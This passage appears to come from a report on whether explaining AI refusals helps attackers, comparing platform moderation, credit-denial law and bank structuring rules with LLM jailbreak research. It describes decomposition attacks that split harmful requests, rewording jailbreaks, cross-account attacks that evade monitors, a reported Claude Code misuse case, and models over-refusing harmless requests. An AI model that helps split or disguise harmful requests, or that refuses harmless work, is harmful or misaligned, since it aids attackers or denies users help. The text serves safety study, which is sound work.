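This is probably the most direct evidence that telling users an exact rule can increase evasion, but it is much weaker than the main results. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that leaving out everyone who submitted nothing may bias the comparison. The people who remained after seeing guidance also contributed on 29.5% more days than their counterparts. Their removals rose by less than that, so they may have had fewer removals per active day. An honest user could also add the missing question mark, get past AutoModerator, and then have the post removed for breaking another rule.

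The result favours disclosure on Reddit, where many people break rules because they don't know them and moderators can usually remove the posts that do. The balance could differ for a chatbot if a single successful request gives someone seriously harmful help. The guidance also relied on matching text, which, like a list of banned words, is easy to get around. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recommend showing people the rules they would want to follow but leaving spam to AutoModerator, because spammers would exploit the messages.

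### What European law requires

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to hosting services, which store information supplied by their users. A host that restricts a user's content because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms must send the user a "statement of reasons". The text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* covers removing, blocking or demoting content, stopping payments, and suspending a service or an account. If the host has the user's contact details, the statement must arrive by the time the restriction starts. Because the rule covers demotion, a host in the EU can't reduce a post's reach and leave its author to guess why, as TikTok creators did when they developed their coded vocabulary.

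The statement must describe the restriction and, if relevant, where it applies and how long it lasts. It must give the facts behind the decision, including whether someone reported the content, and disclose any use of automation. The host also has to cite the law or term at issue, explain why the content broke it, and tell the user how to challenge the decision.

The craft forum would have to tell the potter which term the post broke, that the problem was too many shop links, and whether software had counted them. It is less clear whether the forum would have to disclose the one-in-ten limit. The Act requires a statement to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and specific enough for the user to seek redress effectively. The forum could argue that disclosing the limit would encourage users to post filler to stay within it. The potter could reply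 that users cannot challenge a count without knowing the limit.

Hosts don't have to explain restrictions on "deceptive high-volume commercial content". The Act's preamble links this to deliberate manipulation of a service, for example with bots or fake accounts. A spammer with a thousand accounts would otherwise receive a thousand explanations, and could compare them to learn which messages passed and why the rest were stopped. The exception is narrow because the content has to be all three: deceptive, commercial and high-volume. A fraudster who posts a single advert still gets a reason, as does someone who floods a forum with abuse but sells nothing.

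Article 17's wording probably doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot refusal in 2026. A chatbot that declines to write a bank notice hasn't removed or demoted anything the user supplied. Account suspension is one of the listed restrictions, so suspending a user over stored conversations would come closer, but the chatbot's developer would first have to count as a host. An app that publishes users' AI-generated videos, as OpenAI's Sora app did, would be a host for those videos. In the EU, it would have to give users a reason for taking down a finished video, but probably not for refusing to make one.

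### A legal test for withholding a rule

The US Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies, has a test for when the government may keep such rules secret. Exemption 7(E) lets agencies withhold guidelines for law enforcement investigations or prosecutions if releasing them "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law".

In *Lowenstein v. Department of Homeland Security* (2010), a federal appeals court gave, as an example of a guideline, an instruction to charge only people who evade more than $100,000 in tax. Everyone knows that tax evasion is illegal, but someone who also knew about the instruction could evade $99,000 with little fear of prosecution. Keeping the threshold secret therefore matters much as it does on the craft forum.

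In *Mayer Brown v. IRS* (2009), another appeals court let the IRS withhold settlement guidelines for a type of tax shelter, including the range of percentages it would accept. The agency had to explain logically how disclosure could create a reasonably expected risk that someone would exploit it, but didn't have to prove that anyone had. Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the protected part.

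The Act doesn't apply to companies, but its test shows which parts of Facebook's secrecy are easiest to defend. The company could probably explain how a small extremist group would benefit from learning that it wasn't on the list. It would struggle to make that case for names copied from a public sanctions list, so under the test it would release those names and withhold the others. Much of Facebook's detailed internal definition of "praise" would also be hard to withhold, since a user who reads it and writes something neutral has obeyed the rule.

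Disclosing a category such as "fraud" for the fraud trainer's bank notice would create almost no risk of circumvention. Disclosing the exact score at which a classifier blocks a request would create more, because an attacker who could also see the scores would know how far each attempt's score had to move. The exemption 7(E) test is an incomplete guide for AI developers because it depends only on the risk from disclosure, not on how much honest people would gain. Under that test, it wouldn't matter that the potter needs the figure to check the moderators' count.

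## Do applicants game the reasons given for a credit denial?

In the United States, a lender that denies an application for credit has to tell the applicant why, in a letter called an adverse action notice. Like many explanations of AI refusals, the notice goes to someone who badly wants a different answer, and lenders too worry that people will use the reasons to get an approval they don't deserve.

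### What the notice has to disclose

The main rule is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must either give the principal reasons for a denial or explain that the applicant can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers the regulation. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

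Lenders must give the actual reasons for a credit denial. If a scoring system marked an applicant down for the age of their car, the lender must list "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. If the applicant passed the automated score but failed a human review, the reasons must come from the review. Chatbot users have no guarantee that the reasons they are given for a refusal are the actual ones.

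A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The denial notice can say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The shorter wording is an element-level reason with no threshold or suggested change, although applicants can usually guess whether a higher or lower value would help.

The commentary also suggests a way to pick the reasons from a score. Suppose applicants who only just passed averaged 50 points for card balances and 30 for length of credit history, while a rejected applicant got 20 and 25. The rejected applicant fell 30 points short on balances and 5 on history, so balances would be the first reason given. The largest shortfall may not be the one the applicant can most easily fix.

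The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires more detail when the lender used a credit score. According to the Federal Reserve Board (2011), the notice must generally include the score, the range of possible scores, the date, the score's provider and up to four key factors that lowered it. The lender must add a fifth if the number of recent credit inquiries was a key factor. An applicant might learn that they scored 640 on a scale from 300 to 850, but not what score the lender wanted.

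### What happened to the guidance on algorithms

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB told lenders that they still owed applicants specific reasons when they used complex models. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that these lenders couldn't use a reason from the bureau's sample checklist unless it accurately and specifically identified the cause. The law firm BH Law PLLC describes one of the examples, in which an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, and it could lead the applicant to seek a pay rise that wouldn't help.

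The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the bureau withdrew together. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the withdrawal notice didn't question the content of any of the documents, and that the bureau planned to review whether to reinstate some.

Regulation B and its commentary remain in force, so a lender that uses AI must still give applicants accurate and specific reasons, but it has less guidance on how specific they must be. Skadden (2024), another law firm, noted that the commentary on choosing reasons had not changed materially in more than 20 years, despite the spread of AI models. According to a copy of the regulation's sample forms on CustomsMobile, checked in August 2026, lenders still needn't explain how or why a factor mattered.

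### Paying off a debt and renting someone else's record

Suppose a denial notice lists "proportion of card balances to credit limits" as a reason. The applicant owes $4,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit, so the proportion is 80%. Paying off $2,000 would reduce it to 40%, but so would opening a second card with a $5,000 limit and paying off nothing. The same reason can lead to either change, and both improve this part of the score, but only the first reduces the applicant's debt.

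In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) define gaming as a change in behaviour that affects an algorithm's estimate without affecting the quality it is meant to measure. For a lender, that quality is the ability to repay. Collecting credit cards just to raise a score is gaming, but paying down debt is normally a real improvement because it also lowers the risk of default.

A clearer case of gaming is renting a place on a stranger's credit account. A US cardholder can often add an authorised user, and the account's history may then appear in that person's credit file. Parents use this to help their children build a credit record, but some companies sell places on the accounts of strangers who have paid on time for years. The buyer's score may rise because of someone else's payments, but the buyer is no more likely to repay a loan. If lenders respond by giving less weight to all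 such accounts, children added by their parents lose out as well.

Whether paying off a credit card counts as gaming can depend on what the applicant does next. Someone might borrow $2,000 from a brother, pay off the card a week before applying for a loan, and then use the card to repay him. The lender would see the same credit file as if the applicant had saved the money.

Bambauer and Zarsky's definition, read literally, could also include correcting a mistake. Removing a missed payment that belongs to someone with a similar name raises an applicant's credit score but doesn't change their ability to repay. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, avoid this problem by objecting only to changes that make the evidence less informative. They regard strategic behaviour as beneficial if it corrects an algorithm's error or makes the person more deserving. An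 adverse action notice also tells applicants that they can get a free credit report and dispute its contents, so it helps them correct mistakes, much as an explanation helps users respond to a false refusal.

### When is gaming worth the cost?

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe gaming mathematically. An institution publishes a rule f, which gives each set of features x a value of 1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection. A person with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). It is worth changing when

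f(x′) − f(x) > c(x, x′).

A rejected person gains 2 by being accepted, so they make the change that gets them accepted with the least effort, provided that effort is less than 2.

Their first example is a school that notices that children from homes with more books do better. If it chose pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill the attic with unread books. The institution in the model wants to make the decision that the person's original features would justify, so every change counts as gaming, whether the person pays down debt or rents an account. Later researchers have studied versions in which effort can also change the true outcome.

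Suppose a bank has 100 applicants, one at each score from 1 to 100, and only those who start at 60 or above would repay a loan. Applicants can raise their scores at a cost of 0.1 per point, but doing so doesn't change whether they would repay. Each would pay 1.9 to be accepted but not 2, so none would add more than 19 points.

If the bank announces that it accepts scores of 60 or more, everyone from 41 to 59 raises their score to 60, and the bank makes 19 bad loans. It can do better by requiring 79. Someone at 60 can still reach that for 1.9, but someone at 59 would have to pay 2 and doesn't try. The bank now accepts exactly the people who would repay, but the 19 applicants who start between 60 and 78 have to pay for changes that prove nothing about them.

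Hardt and colleagues' method finds stricter rules like this one. They prove that an algorithm can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule for some kinds of cost, including the price of extra books. For costs in general, finding even an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable. The method also needs a reasonable estimate of what gaming costs people, which a lender may not have.

### How hiding the rule can hurt the lender

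The bank could keep its threshold secret instead. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and people can learn about them from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German project that asked people to donate their data so it could reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. But people who learn this way get some of the rule wrong, and their mistakes can hurt the lender too.

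In the example, the result depends on both the bank's threshold and what applicants believe it to be.

| Real threshold | What applicants believe | Wrong decisions among 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60, because the bank published it | 19 bad loans |
| 60 | 59 | None |
| 79 | 79, because the bank published it | None |
| 79 | 78 | 19 good applicants rejected |
| 79 | 85 | 6 good applicants rejected |

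In the fourth row, the applicants are wrong about the threshold by only one point. Those who start between 60 and 77 raise their scores to 78 and fall just short, while the applicant already at 78 sees no need to change. In the last row, the applicants between 60 and 65 think the threshold is too far away to be worth reaching, so they don't try.

Secrecy helps in the second row because the bank hasn't allowed for gaming, and the applicants who try it don't raise their scores enough to pass. It hurts when the bank has already raised its threshold so high that good applicants can pass only by adjusting their scores. Ghalme and colleagues studied a bank of this latter kind, which sets its threshold for informed applicants but doesn't inform them.

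The extra error caused by secrecy is called the price of opacity. In the model, secrecy can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. Some of those rejections are correct, because the open rule would have accepted an unqualified person. Accepting these people was already an error under the open rule, so their share of the population can't exceed that rule's error rate. Secrecy is therefore certain to increase errors if the share of people whose decision it changes is more than twice that error rate.

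Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of keeping a lender's rule secret, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to one another. They simulated applicants who could change six features, such as card utilisation and the number of credit inquiries, and who learned the rule from other people's results. When applicants saw only a few results, secrecy increased the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points. When they saw 4,096 results, the increase was still about 4 points.

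Secrecy particularly hurt qualified people who had little information. When applicants had few results to learn from, about half of the qualified ones lost an approval they would have got under an open rule. Prosper also had a social network, which the researchers used to model what each person could learn from friends and friends of friends. One user would have got a loan with her real details, but nearly everyone she could learn from had been rejected. She drew the wrong conclusion, changed her details and lost the loan.

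These applicants were simulated, though, and the researchers assumed that they would game the rule whenever it seemed worthwhile. The data covered only approved requests, and the "correct" answers came from Prosper's own risk grades, not repayment records. Ghalme and colleagues also constructed a case in which secrecy reduced errors. Their work shows that a lender can't assume secrecy will make its decisions more accurate, but it doesn't measure how often real applicants exploit what they learn.

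Lenders could also reveal part of the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) considers an institution that discloses a set of possible rules that includes the real one, and proves that choosing the best set can be computationally intractable. An adverse action notice also discloses part of the rule, since it names factors but not their weights. Regulators did not choose its contents by solving this kind of optimization problem.

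### Is the fear of gaming overstated?

Bambauer and Zarsky describe gaming as a series of moves and countermoves. People can avoid an algorithm, change the information it receives or confuse it. The designer can then reveal less, collect more data, make the model more complex, change it often or rely on features that people find hard to alter. Each response can harm people who never gamed anything, for example by reducing their privacy or basing decisions on things they can't change.

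Bambauer and Zarsky argue that US credit law makes gaming easier by requiring transparency and limiting what information lenders can use, but they don't conclude that the law is wrong. Gaming can give people some control over how institutions judge them, even if it makes the judgments less accurate. It can also shift advantages towards people who are more willing or able to do it, and both sides spend time and money on the contest. Bambauer and Zarsky deliberately don't rank these concerns.

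Cofone and Strandburg think institutions exaggerate the danger of gaming. Gaming is harmful only if the algorithm relies on features loosely connected to what the institution cares about. People must also be able to change those features, understand how the algorithm combines them, and end up with a decision they don't deserve. Knowing that a lender looks at repayment history doesn't help an applicant game the decision much if the only way to improve that history is to repay on time.

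Cofone and Strandburg also argue that complex algorithms are harder to game, because an applicant may need to change many features together, and changing only one may achieve nothing. In most cases people can't falsify the data, because somebody else collects it. Institutions can usually disclose a good deal before gaming becomes a serious risk, and Cofone and Strandburg suspect that some cite that risk because they want secrecy for other reasons. A company can also build an algorithm that is harder to game, but this costs more than secrecy.

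The argument from complexity is weaker for an individual notice than for a published formula. A model with 500 features may be impossible to understand as a whole, but a notice lists the few that mattered most in one applicant's case. If one of those is easy to change, the applicant doesn't need to understand the rest of the model. The rest of Cofone and Strandburg's argument still applies, since many of the factors in a credit score are slow to change or difficult to fake.

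Neither article measures how many people game the reasons in their denial notices. A lender could compare applicants who were denied for the same reason, raised their scores by the same amount and then got a loan. If those who opened new credit cards defaulted more often than those who paid down debt, gaming would have raised some of the scores. The lender would still need a comparison group that received less specific reasons to know whether the notices caused the gaming.

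### A European right to know and an American duty to stay silent

European law can require a more useful explanation than the American notice gives. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. She used the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to ask how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment.

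In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled in the case that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

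The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might say that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed €500 less. This is much more informative than "card balances" or the facts and rules that platforms must give when they remove a post. It resembles the reply that helped attackers in Gaikwad's experiments, but a loan applicant would normally get one such answer rather than thousands.

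American banks must also follow a rule that requires secrecy instead of disclosure. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank that suspects money laundering or certain other crimes must file a suspicious activity report with the US Treasury. The bank must not tell the customer about the report or disclose anything that would reveal that it exists. A criminal who found out could move the money, destroy records or change later transactions, for instance by splitting them to stay below a reporting limit.

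The ban also affects honest customers. Someone who deposits $9,000 in cash after selling a car might clear up the suspicion by showing the bank a receipt, but the bank can't tell them it has reported the deposit.

Both rules can apply to the same loan application. A bank that rejects an application because a payslip looks forged still owes the applicant a reason. It might truthfully say that it couldn't verify the applicant's income, without mentioning that it had filed a report.

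The rules differ partly because a lender can't hide a credit denial from the applicant, while a bank can file a suspicious activity report without the customer noticing. An AI refusal is normally as visible as a credit denial, so the ban on disclosing suspicious activity reports provides little support for refusing without a reason. The ban is a closer parallel to keeping quiet about an investigation, such as when a developer flags an account for review after a series of worrying requests.

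### Changing a credit record and rewording a prompt

Saving $2,000 to pay down a card might take months, and the applicant may then have to wait for the new balance to appear in the credit file. Applying again can add another inquiry, which may lower the score. A chatbot user, by contrast, can reword a request in seconds, and an earlier refusal often has no effect on the next attempt, particularly in a new conversation.

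In Hardt and colleagues' model, if each extra point in the bank example cost 0.001 instead of 0.1, every applicant could afford to reach 100, and a stricter threshold would no longer separate those who would repay from those who wouldn't. A safeguard that attackers can satisfy with an effortless change of wording has the same problem, and making it stricter mostly adds false refusals.

Some changes are quick to make but sacrifice much of what the person wanted. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and estimated the cost of each change from the revenue the spammer would lose. A spammer can easily delete a link to malicious software, but the message then loses its purpose. The fraudster who wanted a bank notice loses almost nothing by accepting an invented bank, but someone who wants a fake video of a particular politician gets little from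 a video of an invented one. An element-level reason is therefore safer when removing the element would also defeat the harmful purpose.

Chatbots also have less evidence to check. Lenders get much of their information from banks and credit bureaus, which is why Cofone and Strandburg consider falsified data unlikely. A chatbot's user writes the request and usually supplies the context too, so a fraudster can claim to be a trainer.

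The price of opacity also differs for chatbots, because a user who guesses wrong can guess again. Ghalme and colleagues' applicants guessed at the rule, changed their details once and had to accept the result. A chatbot user falls just short, like the applicant who raises their score to 78 when the bank requires 79, only if they give up early.

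## Can a refusal show where to split a harmful request?

A bakery puts a chatbot on its website and tells it not to give away the recipe for its ginger biscuits. The recipe has six parts:

1. Which flour and fat the bakers use
2. How much of each ingredient goes in
3. Which spices they add
4. How long the dough rests
5. How hot the oven is
6. How to store the biscuits

Decomposition means splitting a request that a system would refuse into parts that each look harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally defines it as a set of requests that together achieve a harmful goal, although no single one does. For example, a bakery's chatbot might refuse to share a whole recipe but still answer questions about parts of it. A customer with an allergy has a good reason to ask about the flour or spices, and someone who bought frozen dough needs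 the oven temperature. A rival baker could ask the same questions over a week and collect most of the recipe.

Now suppose the rival asks for all six parts at once, and the chatbot gives parts 1, 3, 5 and 6 but withholds parts 2 and 4. The rival can safely ask about the answered parts again, perhaps in more detail, and has only the amounts and the resting time left to find. There are 2^6 = 64 possible patterns of answered and withheld parts, so this reply can carry up to 6 bits of information about the boundary, compared with at most 1 bit for a flat refusal.

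The rival could learn the same thing by asking about each part separately. That takes six messages instead of one, but as with the bank notice and its 16 elements, the difference matters little to someone who can send them with a script. The pattern of answers and refusals may also be unreliable, because a model can answer a question in one conversation and decline it in the next. The partial answer still gives the customer with an allergy what they need. OpenAI trains GPT-5 to give partial answers to some risky requests. If a model leaves something out without saying so, only a reader who knows what a complete answer contains will notice.

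### Naming the part that matters

The chatbot might instead explain, "I can't tell you how long the dough rests, because that's what makes the biscuits crisp." This doesn't reveal the time, but it helps a rival whose copies keep coming out soft. Suppose each of the six parts has five plausible settings and the rival has one part wrong. Trying the four alternatives for every part could take 24 more batches. Once the rival knows that the resting time matters, they need at most four more batches.

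*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) surveys the ways true information can cause harm. One is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a particularly potent idea or fact can increase risk even if people already know it. Any cookbook explains that dough needs to rest, but it also contains hundreds of other facts, and the refusal shows the rival which one to work on.

Information about the hazard can save an attacker laboratory experiments, each of which may take weeks and use up scarce materials, while information about the boundary saves some messages, which take seconds to send. A sentence that names the critical detail could therefore help an attacker more than thousands of extra prompts. The danger is small when the detail is obvious, like the bank's name in the fake notice.

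A chatbot can also draw attention to a detail by refusing without an explanation. If it answers every question about the biscuits except the one about resting, the rival can guess that resting matters. The bakery could hide the important question by having the chatbot decline several harmless ones too, or by blocking the whole subject, but customers would then lose the harmless answers.

Sometimes a refusal's explanation draws attention to the wrong detail because the model is wrong about what makes an activity dangerous. A rival who believed the mistaken reason would waste four batches on something irrelevant.

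### Refusals that end with an offer

In *A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed that ChatGPT and Gemini sometimes end a refusal with an offer such as "If you're curious about... just ask". They argue that these offers guide users towards less explicit ways of approaching the restricted topic.

However, their experiments tested rewording, not the offers themselves. They took 50 harmful requests, had a language model reword them to resemble ordinary educational questions, and sent each to 22 models. On average, a reworded request succeeded against 16.5 of the 22. Success rates varied widely between models, and fewer than 20% of the requests succeeded against OpenAI's o3.

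The researchers counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrases from a list of typical refusals, so some successes could have been useless to an attacker. But when they had GPT-5 judge replies from five popular models, it found harmful content in 80% to 96% of the replies.

The study doesn't report how often models add an offer to a refusal or what happens when someone accepts it. Every request opened a new conversation, so no model had refused anything beforehand. The offers may have inspired the attack, but the results can't show that removing them would make a model safer. Testing this would require giving some users refusals with an offer and others the same refusals without one, then comparing what each group obtained next.

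Luo and colleagues also wrote harmless versions of the requests, such as one about a cake shaped like a bomb. Several models, including versions of GPT and Claude, refused these about 20 percentage points more often than the disguised harmful requests. These models seem to have reacted more to alarming words than to meaning. If such a model named the word that caused the refusal, it would reveal a flaw in the safeguard without teaching an attacker anything about bombs.

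An offer probably reveals more the closer it is to the original request. An offer to list the shops that sell the biscuits doesn't help the rival, but one to explain how resting changes ginger dough identifies the missing part and starts to supply it.

### Adding up the leaks

Most safety tests check whether a single reply contains something forbidden. An attacker who splits a request doesn't need such a reply, so *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures what the attacker learns from all the replies together.

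They used multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. A small language model played the attacker, and the researchers recorded how confident it was in the correct answer. It then put harmless-looking subquestions to a larger model protected by filters, collected the answers and returned to the original question. The leakage is

p_after × log(p_after / p_before),

where the two values of p are the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before and after. The logarithm measures how much that confidence has grown, and multiplying by p_after gives less weight to growth that leaves the attacker unsure. Confidence grows ninefold if it rises from 10% to 90% or from 0.1% to 0.9%, but the first rise counts a hundred times as much. If a question has several forbidden answers, the formula adds up the leakage for each of them. Becoming more confident in a harmless conclusion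 doesn't count.

Decomposition leaked more than an iterative search that kept rewording the forbidden question in all four comparisons, although one of the differences wasn't statistically significant. With one of the two small models as the attacker, decomposition leaked an average of 0.95 on the biology questions, compared with 0.43 for the iterative search. The filters also flagged decomposition less often, about 0.3 times per attack compared with 1.2.

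The attacker in this experiment planned later subquestions from the answers it received and used no information from messages that a filter had blanked out. Refusals may help someone decide where to split a request, but decomposition can evidently work without them.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 50 harder biology questions. GPT-5 refused nearly all of them when asked directly, so it got only 1.3% right. When a weak model split the questions into subquestions and combined GPT-5's replies, the share of correct answers rose to between 45% and 51%, even though GPT-5 still declined about half of the subquestions. Some of these correct answers will have been lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice. Splitting made the results worse on questions that a model would answer directly, so an attacker has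 little reason to do it unless the model refuses.

### What a limit on leakage would cost

If a developer could guarantee that no single reply leaks more than a small amount ε, Glukhov and colleagues prove that k replies would leak at most kε, plus an amount that depends on how the replies are related. That extra amount is zero if the replies are independent given what the attacker already believes. To ensure that 100 such independent replies leak at most 1 in total, the developer would have to limit each reply to 0.01.

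One way to enforce this limit is to answer only some of the time, at random, and otherwise return a blank. The probability of answering is

t = ε / (the most that any single reply could leak),

or 1 if that is smaller. If the worst reply could leak 0.5, then t = 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. The system would answer 2% of questions, and honest users would get 2% of the benefit they had before.

A cleverer method could do better than random blanks, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on how useful any method can be. An honest user can learn a lot only if what they want to know differs enough from what the attacker wants to know, or if the replies make the attacker more confident in harmless conclusions. The biscuit customer who asks about storage loses little under such a limit, but the one with an allergy could lose more because they want some of the same information as the rival.

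The calculation assumes that a blank reply leaks nothing, which is reasonable when blanks are assigned purely at random. But an ordinary safeguard refuses because of what the question contains, so a developer tracking leaks this way would have to count refusals and explanations as well as answers.

### How US law treats split deposits

Banks in the United States have faced a similar problem. They must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. The limit is public, so people who want to avoid a report can keep each deposit below it.

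The Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) shows how an explanation can lead someone to split a transaction. In 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf took $100,000 in cash to a casino in Reno to pay a gambling debt. Casino staff explained that they had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque, which a bank issues and guarantees. After learning that banks also had to report large cash transactions, Ratzlaf bought cheques from several banks, each for less than $10,000.

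US law left the limit public and dealt with the splitting instead. If a bank knows that several cash deposits on one day are by or for the same person, it must add them together. Since 1986, it has also been a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, a practice called structuring. In 1994, the Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction because the government hadn't proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress changed the law later that year, so prosecutors no longer have to prove this.

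Adding deposits together causes false alarms. A shopkeeper who takes in about $9,000 a week in cash and deposits it every Friday can look like someone avoiding the limit. The Internal Revenue Service seized legally earned money from some small businesses because of such patterns. It said in 2014 that it would generally stop, and Congress restricted these seizures in 2019.

The precedent suggests that a system can explain a rule openly and still catch people who split requests to get around it. But banks have two advantages over AI developers. They can add up dollars, while nobody has an agreed unit for adding up the harm in a series of questions. They also have to verify their customers' identities, whereas someone may need only an email address to open another chatbot account. Structuring is also a crime in itself, but asking a chatbot several innocent-looking questions usually isn't.

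### Judging a conversation as a whole

The AI equivalent of adding deposits together is a monitor, a separate system that flags a series of requests that seem harmful in combination. In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitors on simulated conversations that split either a harmful or a harmless task into three to thirteen requests. The most successful monitors judged what the AI system was doing at each step, and they scored a harmful conversation higher than a harmless one about 95% of the time.

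That figure doesn't measure when the monitor raised the alarm. The researchers also checked whether the first warning came between the system's first harmful step and the completion of the task. An earlier warning interrupts work that still looks legitimate, and a later one comes too late to prevent data theft. All 17 monitors did poorly on this test when the user had split the task.

*NEXUS* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps a record of each session of a tool-using AI system. In one example, the system reads a sensitive file, summarises it and then sends the contents to an outside address. A monitor that sees only the last step allows it as an ordinary network request, but one that also has a record of the file being read flags it.

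*NEXUS* also counts blocked attempts. In another session, it asked for confirmation before letting the system read a sensitive file because it had already blocked three attempts to delete a file. Otherwise, it would have allowed the read. A refusal can therefore help the monitor identify an attacker, even when it also helps the attacker locate the boundary. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) proposes recording harmful intent separately from harmful content, so that a company can investigate people who repeatedly probe a system even if the system refuses every time.

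The monitor in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) can let a message through, ask about the user's purpose, limit the detail of the answer, suggest something else or refuse. In one example, a user alternated between asking about parental controls and asking how to read someone's text messages secretly. The monitor intervened only on the two requests about reading messages secretly. This example doesn't show how it would treat someone who claimed to be a parent throughout.

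Image generators face the same problem when a user builds a hateful story from panels that each look innocent. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) concludes that checking one prompt or picture at a time isn't enough, and that only services with access to the full session can detect the intent as it develops.

### When the requests come from different accounts

A monitor that keeps a record of only one conversation cannot connect it to the user's next one. *The Violation State* (2026) describes an experiment that triggered ChatGPT's copyright safeguard in 30 separate conversations. ChatGPT started each conversation with the same level of caution. The study was too short to rule out slower, account-wide checks.

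In their 2025 study, Brown and colleagues looked at a user's requests across conversations. Single subquestions gave their classifiers little information. Llama Guard ranked a harmful subquestion above a harmless one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training it on examples of the attack raised this to 76%.

The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge them together. With a larger model as the judge, accuracy by the same measure rose from 71% to 86%, but with the trained Llama Guard it rose only from 76% to 79%. Attackers who mixed in many innocent requests could still cause a lot of false alarms. The method also works only if each person keeps using the same account.

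In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to link requests from different accounts. They built an automated attack that split a cybersecurity task among separate accounts, and a standard monitor caught it only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks. Their own monitor groups similar requests from all users. If a group contains enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and checks whether they belong to one attack.

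| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reads one conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Links accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Reads one conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Links accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Linking accounts helped in both cases, but the attack was harder to find among more harmless traffic. With 27,200 harmless conversations, a 1.5% false alarm rate means about 400 mistaken refusals, more than the 272 harmful conversations in the same traffic. The monitor could catch 85% of attacks in this traffic only by refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations, or about 1,170. A real service would probably have a much smaller share of attacks.

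This monitor may block an honest user because their request resembles those of other customers, so rewording it might not help. A full explanation could reveal what those customers had been doing, and would warn a real attacker that the company had linked the accounts. Banks have a similar reason to keep quiet about suspicious activity reports.

Monitoring one company's accounts also misses what the attacker does elsewhere. In the 2026 experiment, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b planned the task and gave pieces of it to the stronger GPT-5.2. The open model solved none of the difficult tasks alone, but with this help it solved 37% to 40% of them. Anyone can run an open model on their own hardware, so the monitor saw only the pieces sent to GPT-5.2.

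The same paper describes a real case that was easier to reconstruct because all the sessions were on one company's service. Attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against thirty targets and disguised the operation as small, defensive-looking tasks. Anthropic later uncovered it by combining evidence from separate sessions. If attackers divide their requests among several companies, each company has only some of the evidence. The rival baker could ask the bakery's chatbot about the flour and a different chatbot how long ginger dough should rest, and the bakery would not see the second question.

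## Does an explanation help a determined attacker?

An explanation helps attackers only if they do better with it than they could have without it. An attacker who can take a refused question to another chatbot, for example, may never need to know why the first one declined. Researchers could measure an explanation's marginal advantage as the difference in success, attempts or time between an attacker who gets a reason and an otherwise identical attacker who gets only a refusal.

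Whether an explanation helps a determined attacker can depend on whether we measure the chance of success or the number of attempts needed. Suppose that each attempt after a bare refusal has a 5% chance of success, and that giving a reason raises this to 8%. The chance of succeeding within n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance per attempt. Someone who makes ten attempts succeeds 40% of the time without the reason and 57% of the time with it. Someone who makes 100 attempts succeeds more than 99% of the time either way. The reason barely changes this more patient attacker's chance of success, but it reduces the average number of attempts needed from 20 to 12.5.

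### An experiment that would measure it

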